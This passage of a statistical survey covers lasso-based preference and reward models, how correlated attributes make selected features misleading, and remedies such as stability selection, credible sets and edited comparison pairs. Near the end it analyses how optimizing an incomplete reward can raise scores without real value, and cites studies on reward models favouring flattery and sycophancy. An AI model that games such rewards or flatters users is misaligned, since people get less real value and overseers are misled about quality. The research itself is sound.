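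Faletto and Bien developed this idea into cluster stability selection. The analyst divides the attributes into groups, using prior knowledge or their correlations, and keeps each group whose selection frequency passes the threshold. The method then replaces each of these groups with a weighted average of its members. The weights can be equal or proportional to the members' selection frequencies. A sparse version keeps only the member with the highest frequency.

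In the simulation with ten proxies, the sparse version predicted better than stability selection and the lasso, and slightly better than picking the proxy most correlated with the outcome and discarding the others before fitting. Equal weights predicted better still, because averaging cancels some of the proxies' errors. In another simulation, with five good proxies and ten poor ones, weights proportional to selection frequency worked best. These weights also gave the best predictions on real data, predicting the flowering time of 1,058 plants from 1,000 genetic variants.

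However, weights that improve prediction do not measure what people value. If each refit selects only one of two tied attributes, their weights equal their selection frequencies. The half-sample calculation implies that these weights will be more lopsided than 0.9 to 0.1 in a fifth of datasets.

The error bound also applies to groups, with $p$ as the number of groups and $q$ as the average number of groups selected. But its original form requires the irrelevant groups to be exchangeable, which is doubtful when their sizes differ. If five unrelated, irrelevant attributes each enter 20% of refits independently, at least one enters in $1-0.8^5\approx67\%$ of refits. A broad group can therefore get a high frequency just by having many members, so the attributes in a group should be close substitutes.

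### Removing the correlation first

Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, remove the correlations before fitting the lasso. They rank the variables by how well they predict the outcome, then subtract from each variable the part that higher-ranked variables can predict. This is the Gram–Schmidt process, and the resulting variables are uncorrelated. They then apply stability selection to the new variables and report each one under its original name.

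The test used simulated datasets with 50 observations and 500 variables. The variables formed five groups, with correlations from 0.2 to 0.9 within groups and one relevant variable in each. Decorrelation improved both stability and selection accuracy. Without the ranking, and with the relevant variable last in its group, stability still improved, but the method found no relevant variables at any threshold.

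On a version of the vitamin B2 data with 71 samples, decorrelation raised the stability index from about 0.2 to 0.75. The method selected two genes, with frequencies of 0.945 and 0.805.

The names no longer mean what they did, though. In the running example, the label covariances are 0.50 for "informative" and 0.48 for "thorough". If "informative" ranks first, it stays as it is, and "thorough" becomes

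$$\frac{d_{i2}-0.95\,d_{i1}}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}},$$

which is thoroughness beyond what informativeness predicts. Its label covariance is only $(0.48-0.475)/0.312\approx0.016$. If "thorough" ranks first, it keeps its 0.48, and what remains of "informative" has a label covariance of about 0.14. At $\lambda=0.20$, the lasso selects only the attribute that ranks first. That attribute gets credit for everything the two have in common, and a reader who sees only its original name has no way of knowing this.

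Every half-sample uses the same ranking from the full dataset, as in the Stable Lasso. If two attributes are tied and "informative" happens to rank first, it will have a selection frequency close to 100%. The method would then produce a false winner in nearly all datasets, rather than in a fifth of them.

### Credible sets

Some Bayesian methods can report directly that one of several attributes matters without specifying which. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduces SuSiE ("sum of single effects") for this purpose and applies it to genetics, where neighbouring variants can have correlations above 0.99.

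The SuSiE paper illustrates its aim with four variables that form two identical pairs, where one variable in each pair affects the outcome. The elastic net selects all four. Stability selection selects none, because no variable stands out from its copy. The ideal answer is that each pair contains a relevant variable, which SuSiE expresses with two credible sets. A 95% credible set is a set of variables with at least a 95% probability of containing one with a nonzero true weight.

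The method builds these sets as follows:

1. Assume that exactly one attribute has an effect, and compute the probability that it is each of the candidates.
2. Sort the attributes by this probability and add them to the set until the total reaches 95%.
3. To allow for several effects, fit several of these single-effect models in turn, each to what the others leave unexplained, and repeat until the results settle.

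Analysts often discard sets whose members are not close substitutes. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* requires every pair of variants in a set to have an absolute correlation of at least 0.5.

SuSiE was originally a method for linear regression. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) extends it to survival times, fitting each single effect while holding the others fixed. The Bradley–Terry likelihood has the same form as a Cox likelihood in which each pair of responses is its own stratum, so a similar extension should work for preference models.

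Unlike cluster stability selection, SuSiE does not need groups in advance, and its credible sets shrink when the data favour one attribute. But the assumption of a single effect can make it too confident. Suppose "informative" and "thorough" are equally good proxies for usefulness, with a correlation of 0.95 and label covariances near 0.49. In a single-effect fit, the log odds between them are roughly $0.65\,nG$. With 1,000 pairs, chance differences leave only one of them in the 95% credible set in about 65% of datasets. With 15,000 pairs, the figure is about 90%.

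Such a set is still correct by its definition, because both attributes would have nonzero weights in a regression that included both. But it would be wrong, as Wang and colleagues warn, to conclude that the missing attribute has no effect. A further single effect may sometimes recover that attribute.

### An example of a report by group

Suppose an analyst has 500 pairs and 24 attributes. Before looking at people's choices, the analyst sorts the attributes into 18 groups of close substitutes. The table shows invented results from 100 half-samples at $\lambda=0.20$. The figures for "informative" and "thorough" come from the half-sample calculation for a gap of half a standard error.

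| Group | Selection frequency of each member | Both selected | Selection frequency of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, thorough | 0.94, 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Polite | 0.97 | | 0.97 |
| Truthful, well sourced | 0.41, 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Concise | 0.21 | | 0.21 |
| 14 other groups | all below 0.10 | | all below 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.9 for single attributes, the analyst would report "informative" and "polite" and leave out "thorough". With the same threshold for groups, the analyst would report "informative or thorough" and "polite". Counting "truthful" and "well sourced" together raises their selection frequency, but it stays below 0.9.

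The average half-sample selects three groups, so the bound on false selections is $9/(0.8\times18)\approx0.63$ groups. A single-effect fit for the first group would give "informative" a probability of about 0.91 and "thorough" about 0.09, so the 95% credible set would contain both.

The analyst could then write: "People tended to prefer responses that were more polite, and responses that were more informative or more thorough. These 500 choices do not show whether informativeness, thoroughness or something they share accounts for the second preference."

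## Why a short explanation need not be a faithful one

If an L1-penalized preference model selects only "thorough", an analyst may write that people prefer thorough responses. That sentence accurately describes how the model predicts choices, but it may be wrong about why people made them, even if the model predicts very well.

### What an explanation can be faithful to

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It contrasts this with a plausible explanation, which is one that people find convincing. The paper advises against asking people to judge faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. "Informative" and "thorough" are both plausible reasons to prefer a response, so an analyst can't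 use plausibility to choose between them.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition and adds that researchers have to rely on proxies because they cannot observe a language model's decision process directly. A linear preference model is much easier to explain because its weights describe its computation exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Here the claim holds for the weighted sum, but not for the attribute scores, which often come from a language model that is hard to explain.

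However, the preference model did not make the choices. Compare a lender that uses a model to turn down loan applications. US law requires the lender to give applicants the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that these reasons must reflect the basis of the model's decision. An accurate account of the lender's model is what the applicant needs, because the decision rests on that model. A preference model only predicts choices that people made without it. An explanation based on its weights could therefore be faithful to any of the following:

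- **The fitted model.** The explanation names the attributes that the model uses.
- **The pattern in the labels.** It names the attributes that would have nonzero weights in an unpenalized model fitted to unlimited data.
- **People's reasons.** It names what led people to prefer one response to the other.

A list of the nonzero weights is automatically faithful to the fitted model, but the other two claims need further evidence. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue similarly about models in science. Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Even when both are perfect, they don't show that the model works the same way as the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin allow that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if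 it also fits existing theory or other evidence.

Shanklin and colleagues describe a later proposal by Jacovi and Goldberg that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain people attribute to it. By that standard, the evidence an explanation needs depends on its wording. "The model uses thoroughness to predict choices" is a claim about the model. Most readers would take "people prefer thorough responses" to mean that thoroughness caused the choices, so that claim needs evidence about people.

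### Two tests that disagree

Even faithfulness to a model can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a preference model gives "informative" and "thorough" a weight of 0.25 each and "polite" a weight of 0.15. As before, the correlation between "informative" and "thorough" is 0.95, and "polite" is uncorrelated with both. If one response is ahead by one standard deviation on all three attributes, its weighted sum is 0.65. An analyst who can name only one attribute wants to know whether "informative" or "polite" better explains that sum.

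Two common tests of faithfulness are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An explanation is sufficient if the score falls little when only the attribute it names is known, and comprehensive if the score falls a lot when that attribute is unknown. For each unknown difference, the table uses the expected value given the known ones.

| Explanation | Fall when only this attribute is known | Fall when only this attribute is unknown |
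|---|---|---|
| "Informative" | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| "Polite" | 0.50 | 0.15 |

"Informative" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it also predicts "thorough". But "polite" is better by comprehensiveness, because no other attribute can replace it. If the analyst treated unknown attributes as ties instead, "informative" would score better on both tests.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that these have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. But all these tests compare an explanation with a model. In *RewardExplainer*, for example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrite responses to add or remove a named behaviour and check whether a reward model's score changes as expected.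 The results are evidence about the reward model, not about people.

### Equal accuracy, different explanations

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Identical attributes are a counterexample, since two models can use different ones and still make the same predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same internal mechanism. Accuracy on held-out pairs is evidence only about outputs.

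Suppose people value both attributes equally, with true weights of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.95, each attribute's covariance with the label is 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.4875. The full model explains 2 × 0.25 × 0.4875 ≈ 24.4% of the label variance, and either attribute alone explains 0.4875² ≈ 23.8%. If the differences are jointly normal, the full model predicts the preferred response in about 69.7% of pairs and either single-attribute model in about 69.5%. An analyst would need roughly 33,000 held-out pairs for that gap to reach two standard errors. Each single-attribute model leaves out half of what people value, and the two are equally accurate, so an analyst could not choose between them with any number of held-out pairs.

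Comparing accuracies uses only part of the information in the labels. With 15,000 pairs, an unpenalized logistic regression could show that both attributes belong in the pattern, if the scores measure them accurately. The regression would be weaker evidence about people's reasons, because the weights also depend on how closely each score tracks what people care about, as in the earlier example of usefulness.

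### The range of good models

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with similar accuracy. It is named after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Leo Breiman applied the name to statistics in 2001. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) cites an example from autonomous driving, where models with similar validation performance gave significantly different explanations of the same predictions.

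Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models together. Their Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose expected loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. For each model in the set, they measure its reliance on an attribute:

$$\text{model reliance}=\frac{\text{expected loss with the attribute scrambled}}{\text{expected loss}}.$$

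Scrambling replaces the attribute's value with the value from another randomly chosen observation. A reliance of 1 means scrambling leaves the model's loss unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

The table applies this to linear models with squared error. "Informative" and "thorough" each have a true weight of 0.25, and "polite" has a true weight of 0.15. The reference model uses these weights, and the tolerance is 0.01.

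| Model | Loss | Reliance on "thorough" | Reliance on "polite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attributes | 0.734 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| "Informative" and "polite" | 0.740 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| "Thorough" and "polite" | 0.740 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| Range over the Rashomon set | 0.734 to 0.744 | 1.00 to 1.84 | 1.02 to 1.10 |

A good model can ignore "thorough" or depend on it heavily, but every good model makes some use of "polite". An analyst can therefore be more confident that "polite" belongs in the pattern than that "thorough" does, even though "polite" has the smaller weight. Fisher and colleagues reasoned this way about COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one good model in their set depended on those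 variables as much as COMPAS did. Applying the method to people's reasons would require a similar assumption about people.

### Listing the alternatives

Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara have developed several ways to find the alternatives that a lasso fit leaves out. The simplest, in *Finding Alternate Features in Lasso* (2016), removes one selected feature, keeps the other weights fixed, and checks which excluded features would get a nonzero weight in its place. A smaller increase in the penalized objective means a better substitute. In the running example, with label covariances of 0.50 and 0.48 and $\lambda=0.20$, replacing "informative" with "thorough" raises the objective by 0.006. Removing "informative" without a replacement raises it by 0.045.

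Hara and Maehara (2017), in *Enumerate Lasso Solutions for Feature Selection*, list whole models instead of single substitutes:

1. Fit the lasso and report the solution.
2. For each feature in that solution, refit the lasso without it and add the result to a waiting list.
3. Report the model on the waiting list with the lowest objective, then repeat step 2 for that model.

They used this to predict the activity of a gene related to flowering from 216,130 genetic features of 167 plant samples. The objective values of the top 50 models were within 0.05% of the best, and their test errors were within 2% of the lasso solution's. The lasso solution had 45 features. The 34th model dropped eight of them, added two others and had a slightly lower test error. With only 33 test samples, a small difference in either direction could easily be due to chance.

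Listing every good model soon becomes impractical. Choosing one attribute from each of ten pairs of near-duplicates gives 1,024 possible lists. In *Convex Hull Approximation of Nearly Optimal Lasso Solutions*, Hara and Maehara (2018) therefore look for a small number of very different models. They tested their method on posts from two newsgroups, one about IBM PC hardware and the other about Mac hardware. It found 500 models with objective values within 5% of the best. The lasso solution classified 81% of test posts correctly, and the 500 models classified between 77% and 83% correctly. Together, the 500 models used 889 words, while 500 models from the 2017 method used 39. Only the new method found the plainly relevant word "macintosh".

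Pantazis and Tsamardinos (2017), in *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso*, call it misleading to give domain experts only one of several equivalent solutions. But even a full list would not show which solution is right. Hara and Maehara prove that, under certain conditions, their enumeration will reach a model with the correct features, but they acknowledge that identifying that model requires another criterion, such as test error or interpretability. Test error cannot distinguish between equally accurate models, and interpretability is not evidence about people's reasons.

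### A guarantee about reward differences

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies preference models in which only $k$ of $p$ true weights are nonzero. Its motivating example is someone who chooses a smartphone mainly by its price, camera and interface. Its theoretical results assume such sparsity and do not test whether people's preferences have it.

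They measure error by how well the fitted weights $\hat w_j$ reproduce the true reward difference for each pair, which is the weighted sum with the true weights $w_j$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_j(\hat w_j-w_j)\,d_{ij}\Big)^2.$$

Without a penalty, this error is of order $p/n$, so the number of pairs has to grow in proportion to the number of attributes. If the true weights are sparse, the best possible rate is $k\log(p/k)/n$, which grows only slowly with $p$. Yao and colleagues prove two bounds for the L1 penalty, both with $\lambda$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$:

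| Rate | Order of the bound | Effect of four times as many pairs | Condition on correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $\sqrt{k\log p/n}$ | Halves the bound | None |
| Fast | $k\log p/n$ | Divides the bound by four | Restricted eigenvalue condition |

The slow rate holds even when two attributes are identical, because the error depends only on reward differences. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for "informative" and 0 for "thorough", but a fitted model swaps them. At a correlation of 0.95, its error is 0.5² × 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.025. A model with both weights at zero has an error of 0.25, ten times as large. The squared distance between the fitted and true weights gives the opposite ranking, with 0.5 for the swapped model and 0.25 for the model with zero weights. A model can therefore have a small error in reward differences and still be completely wrong about which attribute matters.

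The fast rate comes with a bound on the weights themselves, but only under the restricted eigenvalue condition. Let $v$ be any nonzero set of weight errors concentrated on a few attributes, in the sense that for some set $S$ of at most $k$ attributes, the absolute errors outside $S$ sum to no more than three times those inside. Writing $C$ for the correlation matrix of the standardized differences, the condition requires

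$$v^\top C\,v\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_j v_j^2.$$

The condition requires any such error in the weights to cause a substantial error in the reward differences. Moving one unit of weight from "thorough" to "informative" is the error $v=(1,-1)$. The left side is 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1 and the right side is 1, so the condition fails. It fails for any two standardized attributes with a correlation above 0.5. A constant smaller than one half would allow higher correlations but loosen the bound. Yao and colleagues also mention a stricter condition, incoherence, which with five relevant attributes would rule out any correlation above 1/160. Even unrelated attributes would often exceed that by chance in a sample of 15,000 pairs. Their theory therefore guarantees accurate weights only when no two attributes are close substitutes.

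Their experiments also measure prediction. In the simulations, they drew 100 features independently, and the L1 penalty gave smaller errors in reward differences than unpenalized fitting, especially when few true weights were nonzero or there were few pairs. They then trained neural reward models on two public preference datasets, with an L1 penalty on the last layer. With the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 67.7% on one dataset and from 64.4% to 65.5% on the other. The penalized results use the penalty strength with the highest average test accuracy out of about a dozen, so they are probably slightly overstated.

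Training only the last layer and setting $\lambda$ by a fixed formula gave larger gains, of at least 3%. On the first dataset, the model used about 92 of its 2,048 features (4.5%) with 800 pairs and about 154 (7.5%) with 3,200 pairs. The number of features used therefore depends on the amount of data, so it isn't a direct count of the things people care about. These features are also coordinates inside a neural network rather than named attributes. Rotating the coordinates could turn a short list of nonzero weights into a long one without changing any prediction.

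### What a zero weight means

A common misreading starts from a zero weight and concludes that people do not care about the attribute. What a zero weight establishes is that the attribute's residual covariance is no larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. To see how little this implies, suppose there are unlimited data, two attributes with a positive correlation $\rho$, and a positive fitted weight on "informative". The lasso then gives "thorough" a weight of zero whenever its true weight is in the range

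$$-\frac{\lambda}{1-\rho}\;\le\;w_2\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1+\rho}.$$

At $\lambda=0.20$ and a correlation of 0.95, this range runs from −4 to about 0.10. The table shows three groups of people for whom the model would give "thorough" a weight of zero.

| True weight on "informative" | True weight on "thorough" | Label covariances | Lasso weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.495 and 0.480 | 0.295 and 0 |
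| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 and 0.475 | 0.300 and 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.515 and 0.460 | 0.315 and 0 |

People in the first row value thoroughness, people in the second are indifferent to it, and people in the third dislike it when informativeness is equal. The L1-penalized model selects the same attributes for all three groups and gives "informative" nearly the same weight in each. With enough pairs and accurate scores, an unpenalized regression could distinguish the groups.

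But even a true weight of zero would not show that people don't care about an attribute. If half the annotators prefer concise responses and the other half dislike them equally strongly, their preferences cancel out, and a single model fitted to everyone gives "concise" a weight near zero. An attribute can also have a small standardized weight because it hardly varies, as with coherence in HelpSteer2.

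A nonzero weight needs similar care, as the earlier example of "overall quality" shows.

### One layer out of sixteen

The same misreading can occur when the inputs are parts of a neural network instead of attributes. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) investigated where training on human preferences affects a language model. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each of the 16 layers, Chaudhury measured the distance between the two versions' activations. A lasso model then used these distances to predict a gain in how strongly the model favoured the preferred response.

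Only layer 8 had a nonzero weight, −0.18. Chaudhury says this confirms "a sparse and highly localized attribution pattern". But the paper does not report the correlations between the 16 distances, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably strongly correlated. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total that it passes on, so a difference that appears at layer 7 usually persists at layer 8. A lasso could then select layer 8 alone even if several neighbouring layers predicted the gain almost equally well.

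With only 80 pairs, the choice among neighbours could also be due to chance. If two layers had a correlation of 0.95 and the true gap between their covariances with the standardized outcome were 0.02, the weaker layer would enter first in roughly 29% of samples. Chaudhury chose $\lambda$ by five-fold cross-validation, which is reasonable for prediction but does not make the choice of layer more reliable. The weight is also negative, meaning that a larger change at layer 8 went with a smaller gain, which does not fit easily with the idea that this layer carries the benefit of the training.

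The paper's separate causal test is better evidence because it does not depend on how a lasso divides weight among correlated layers. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much more strongly the base model then favoured the preferred responses. The effect was concentrated in a narrow range of middle layers. Copying in random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect, and copying from the base model into the tuned one changed little.

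The lasso's zero weights are misleading. Layer 9 had a weight of zero, yet changing it clearly affected the model's behaviour. In a further test, Chaudhury copied only the four main components of the tuned activations at that layer and got nearly the same effect as copying all of them, 161.6 compared with 160.3. The causal test therefore supports localization to a group of middle layers, though only for one pair of models and a small sample from one dataset, as Chaudhury acknowledges. The lasso result adds little to this and gives no good reason to single out layer 8.

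### What short models are good for

Sparse models are still useful, partly because people can check and contest them. In the 2016 study, Hara and Maehara also fitted a lasso to tell posts about medicine from posts about space. It selected 31 words, including "gordon". The closest substitutes for that word included "banks", "skepticism" and "shameful", all of which came from the signature of Gordon Banks, a frequent poster in the medical group. The model had learned to recognize one person's signature, and would probably do worse on posts without it. Someone reading 31 words can notice an odd one and investigate, which is much harder with thousands of small weights. In a preference model, a large weight on response length could prompt the same kind of check.

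Hara and Maehara also suggest that users could swap a selected feature for a substitute that better fits their background knowledge. The swap may be sensible if the user has independent evidence that the substitute is the real cause. Otherwise, it makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful. For example, an analyst who replaces "thorough" with "informative" because it sounds like a better reason has learned nothing new about the people who made the choices.

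Some preferences may really depend on only a few attributes, as in the smartphone example, and assuming sparsity then helps. But the penalty produces short lists whether or not the assumption is correct, so evidence for it has to come from somewhere else.

Analysts often need only predictions. Oh and Jin accept that a model's record of accuracy can justify relying on its predictions, even if nobody knows whether it works as people do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, built a reward model from 256 selected directions in a language model's activations. With 1,000 labelled examples, it had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared on a truthfulness dataset and beat most of them on two safety datasets, while training less than 1% as many parameters. Its last step is a small neural network, so it has no readable list of weights. Someone who only wants to rank new responses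 does not need one, as long as the features remain related to people's choices as they were in the training data.

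## Data that separate correlated attributes, and rewards used where they separate

To learn whether people value informativeness or thoroughness, an analyst needs pairs in which one response is more thorough and the other more informative. The distinction also matters when developers train an assistant to score highly on the preference model, because training can produce responses that are thorough but uninformative.

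### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose an analyst fits both weights by least squares without a penalty. The variance of the estimated difference between them is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the label variance that the attributes leave unexplained. For a given $\sigma^2$, a correlation of 0.95 requires 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times as many comparisons as a correlation of zero. The table shows the number of pairs that gives a standard error of 0.1 when $\sigma^2$ is 0.75, about its value in the running example.

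| Correlation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 750 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 15,000 |

The variance of the total weight has $1+\rho$ in place of $1-\rho$, so correlation makes the total slightly easier to estimate.

### Choosing pairs on which the attributes disagree

Attribute scores from a language model are much cheaper than human choices, so an analyst can score a large pool of pairs and ask people only about those with the largest gaps between the two attribute differences. If the differences are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps are about 4.4 times as informative as random pairs about the difference between the weights. The analyst then needs about 680 human choices from a pool of 6,800 pairs, instead of 3,000 choices on random pairs. Using only the top 1% reduces the number of choices to about 355 but requires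 a pool of 35,500 pairs.

This selection does not bias the weights if the linear model is correct, because it uses the attribute scores and not people's choices. But it favours pairs that the judge scored wrongly. If scoring errors account for half the variance of the gap, pairs with a measured gap of 0.6 have a true gap of 0.3 on average. A second judge could rescore the chosen pairs before people see them.

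Active preference learning automates the choice of pairs to compare. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that pick the comparison with the highest expected information gain, or the one that rules out the most candidate rewards. When most of the remaining uncertainty is about how weight divides between two attributes, an information-gain method should favour pairs in which each option scores higher on one of them.

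### Editing one attribute at a time

If natural pairs rarely separate two attributes, an analyst can create pairs that do. For example, a language model can rewrite a response to be more thorough but no more informative, and people then choose between the two versions. If half the pairs differ only in thoroughness and the other half only in informativeness, the correlation between the attribute differences can be close to zero.

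In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used edited pairs of responses to compare people with reward models, the preference models that developers use for training. They edited responses to increase length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. In a sample of natural pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. The correlation between jargon and people's choices was lower on the edited pairs than on the natural ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that in natural responses these features occur together with other, uncontrolled features.

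This method's main weakness is that edits can change other attributes. Suppose people value only informativeness, with a true weight of 0.5, and an edit that raises thoroughness by one standard deviation also raises informativeness by 0.3. People will prefer the edited version, and an analyst who assumes the edit changed only thoroughness will give thoroughness a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they told it to change only the target attribute. They therefore rewrite each response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, which have both lost the typos. To test this, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The effect should be about zero, but comparing originals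 with single rewrites gave an effect that grew with the number of typos. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect near zero.

Rewriting twice cancels unwanted changes only if they do not depend on the direction of the edit. That is doubtful for near-synonymous attributes, since making a response more thorough probably adds information and making it less thorough removes some. Scoring every edited pair on both attributes and fitting both weights is safer. The wording of the instruction also matters because, as Reber and colleagues point out, a different instruction changes the attribute being edited.

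Some researchers label the edited pairs by rule instead of asking people. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model name the attributes that determine quality and rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. They then labelled the better version as preferred. Their theory uses an L1-constrained regression and assumes that editing a relevant attribute leaves the irrelevant ones unchanged. Under that assumption, they show that the attribute differences within pairs have little correlation, and the error in the weights grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. Real edits often change irrelevant attributes too, so they also matched pairs of answers with unrelated questions and labelled each pair a tie. In one comparison, the full method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models,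 from 81.2% to 87.8%.

These results show that better-separated data can improve a reward model, but they don't show what people value, because the language model and the labelling rule determined which version counted as better. A labelling rule can also be wrong. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the edited response always lost, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, which people often like.

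### Asking people which attribute mattered

An analyst can also ask people for their reasons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which option was better and which features mattered, and treated any feature a person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. They created extra training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the person's choice.

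In a preference model built from named attributes, such a swap only reverses the sign of an attribute difference. Suppose a person prefers a response that scores 1.1 higher on thoroughness and 1.0 higher on informativeness, and mentions only thoroughness. The extra pair has differences of 1.1 and −1.0 with the same label. If everyone mentions only thoroughness and the analyst adds one such copy of every pair, the correlation between the two attributes becomes zero. The covariance between informativeness and the label also becomes zero, whatever people value. The method therefore separates the attributes completely, but it relies on the stated reasons being correct and complete.

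Peng and colleagues tested their approach on choices between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. In simulations and in a study with 36 people, it needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from choices alone, especially when only one feature mattered. People who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, though each group had just 12 members. However, the researchers had given participants the scoring rules, so the study shows that people can report a rule they have just learned, which is easier than explaining their own preferences.

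Hwang and colleagues extended the idea to free-form reasons. Their system represents a reason such as "the cube is larger" as a direction in an embedding space. It trains the part of the reward along that direction to explain the choice, and keeps the rest of the reward about equal for the two options. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours. On the picking task, an ordinary reward model trained on both tasks ranked 60% of pairs correctly, and the system with reasons ranked 82% correctly. A version with reasons for only a quarter of the training pairs reached 78%. Adding more comparisons without reasons helped little. The reasons came from a program and were always correct, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real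 ones may be noisy or expensive to collect.

Movva and colleagues used a language model to check whether annotators' written explanations matched the features they had learned from preference data. For each of 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, the model checked whether the explanation matched any of the four features active for that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it used four random inactive features. The learned features therefore capture differences that annotators notice and mention.

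This is weaker evidence that those features caused the choices. An active feature is one on which the two responses differ, and people explaining a choice are likely to mention a difference whether or not it was decisive. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the features affect preferences causally, and cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper on how poorly people describe their own reasoning. The check would also help little with near-synonyms, since "it gave more detail" could match both "informative" and "thorough". Asking for reasons is probably most useful for suggesting which attributes to separate with edited pairs.

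### Optimizing a reward that omits an attribute

Suppose again that people value both attributes equally, with true weights of 0.25, and a developer uses a reward that contains only "thorough". Without a penalty, the fitted weight on "thorough" is about 0.49, because it also reflects the value of the informativeness that usually comes with thoroughness. The table shows what happens when a response becomes two standard deviations more thorough.

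| Change in informativeness | Change in reward | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| +1.9 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| 0 | +0.98 | +0.50 |
| −2 | +0.98 | 0 |
| −3 | +0.98 | −0.25 |

In the original data, a response that is two standard deviations ahead on thoroughness is on average 1.9 ahead on informativeness, so the reward is right on average. In the third row, the reward rises as much but people gain nothing. The gap between the two attributes there is 4, more than 12 times its standard deviation in the original data. Held-out pairs from the same source would contain no gap close to that size, so high accuracy on them would not reveal the problem.

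An easy check is to compare this reward with one that contains only "informative". The two are equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but in the third row they change by 0.98 in opposite directions. People should directly judge responses on which equally accurate models differ greatly.

How soon the attributes separate depends on how the developer optimizes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty for departing from the original language model. For weak optimization of strength $\beta$, the average of any property $g$ of the responses changes by approximately

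$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,r),$$

where the covariance is over the original model's responses to a given question. If thoroughness and informativeness have a positive correlation in those responses, rewarding thoroughness initially raises both. Choosing the best of several responses has a similar effect. If the two attributes are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the most thorough of 16 responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on thoroughness and 1.68 on informativeness.

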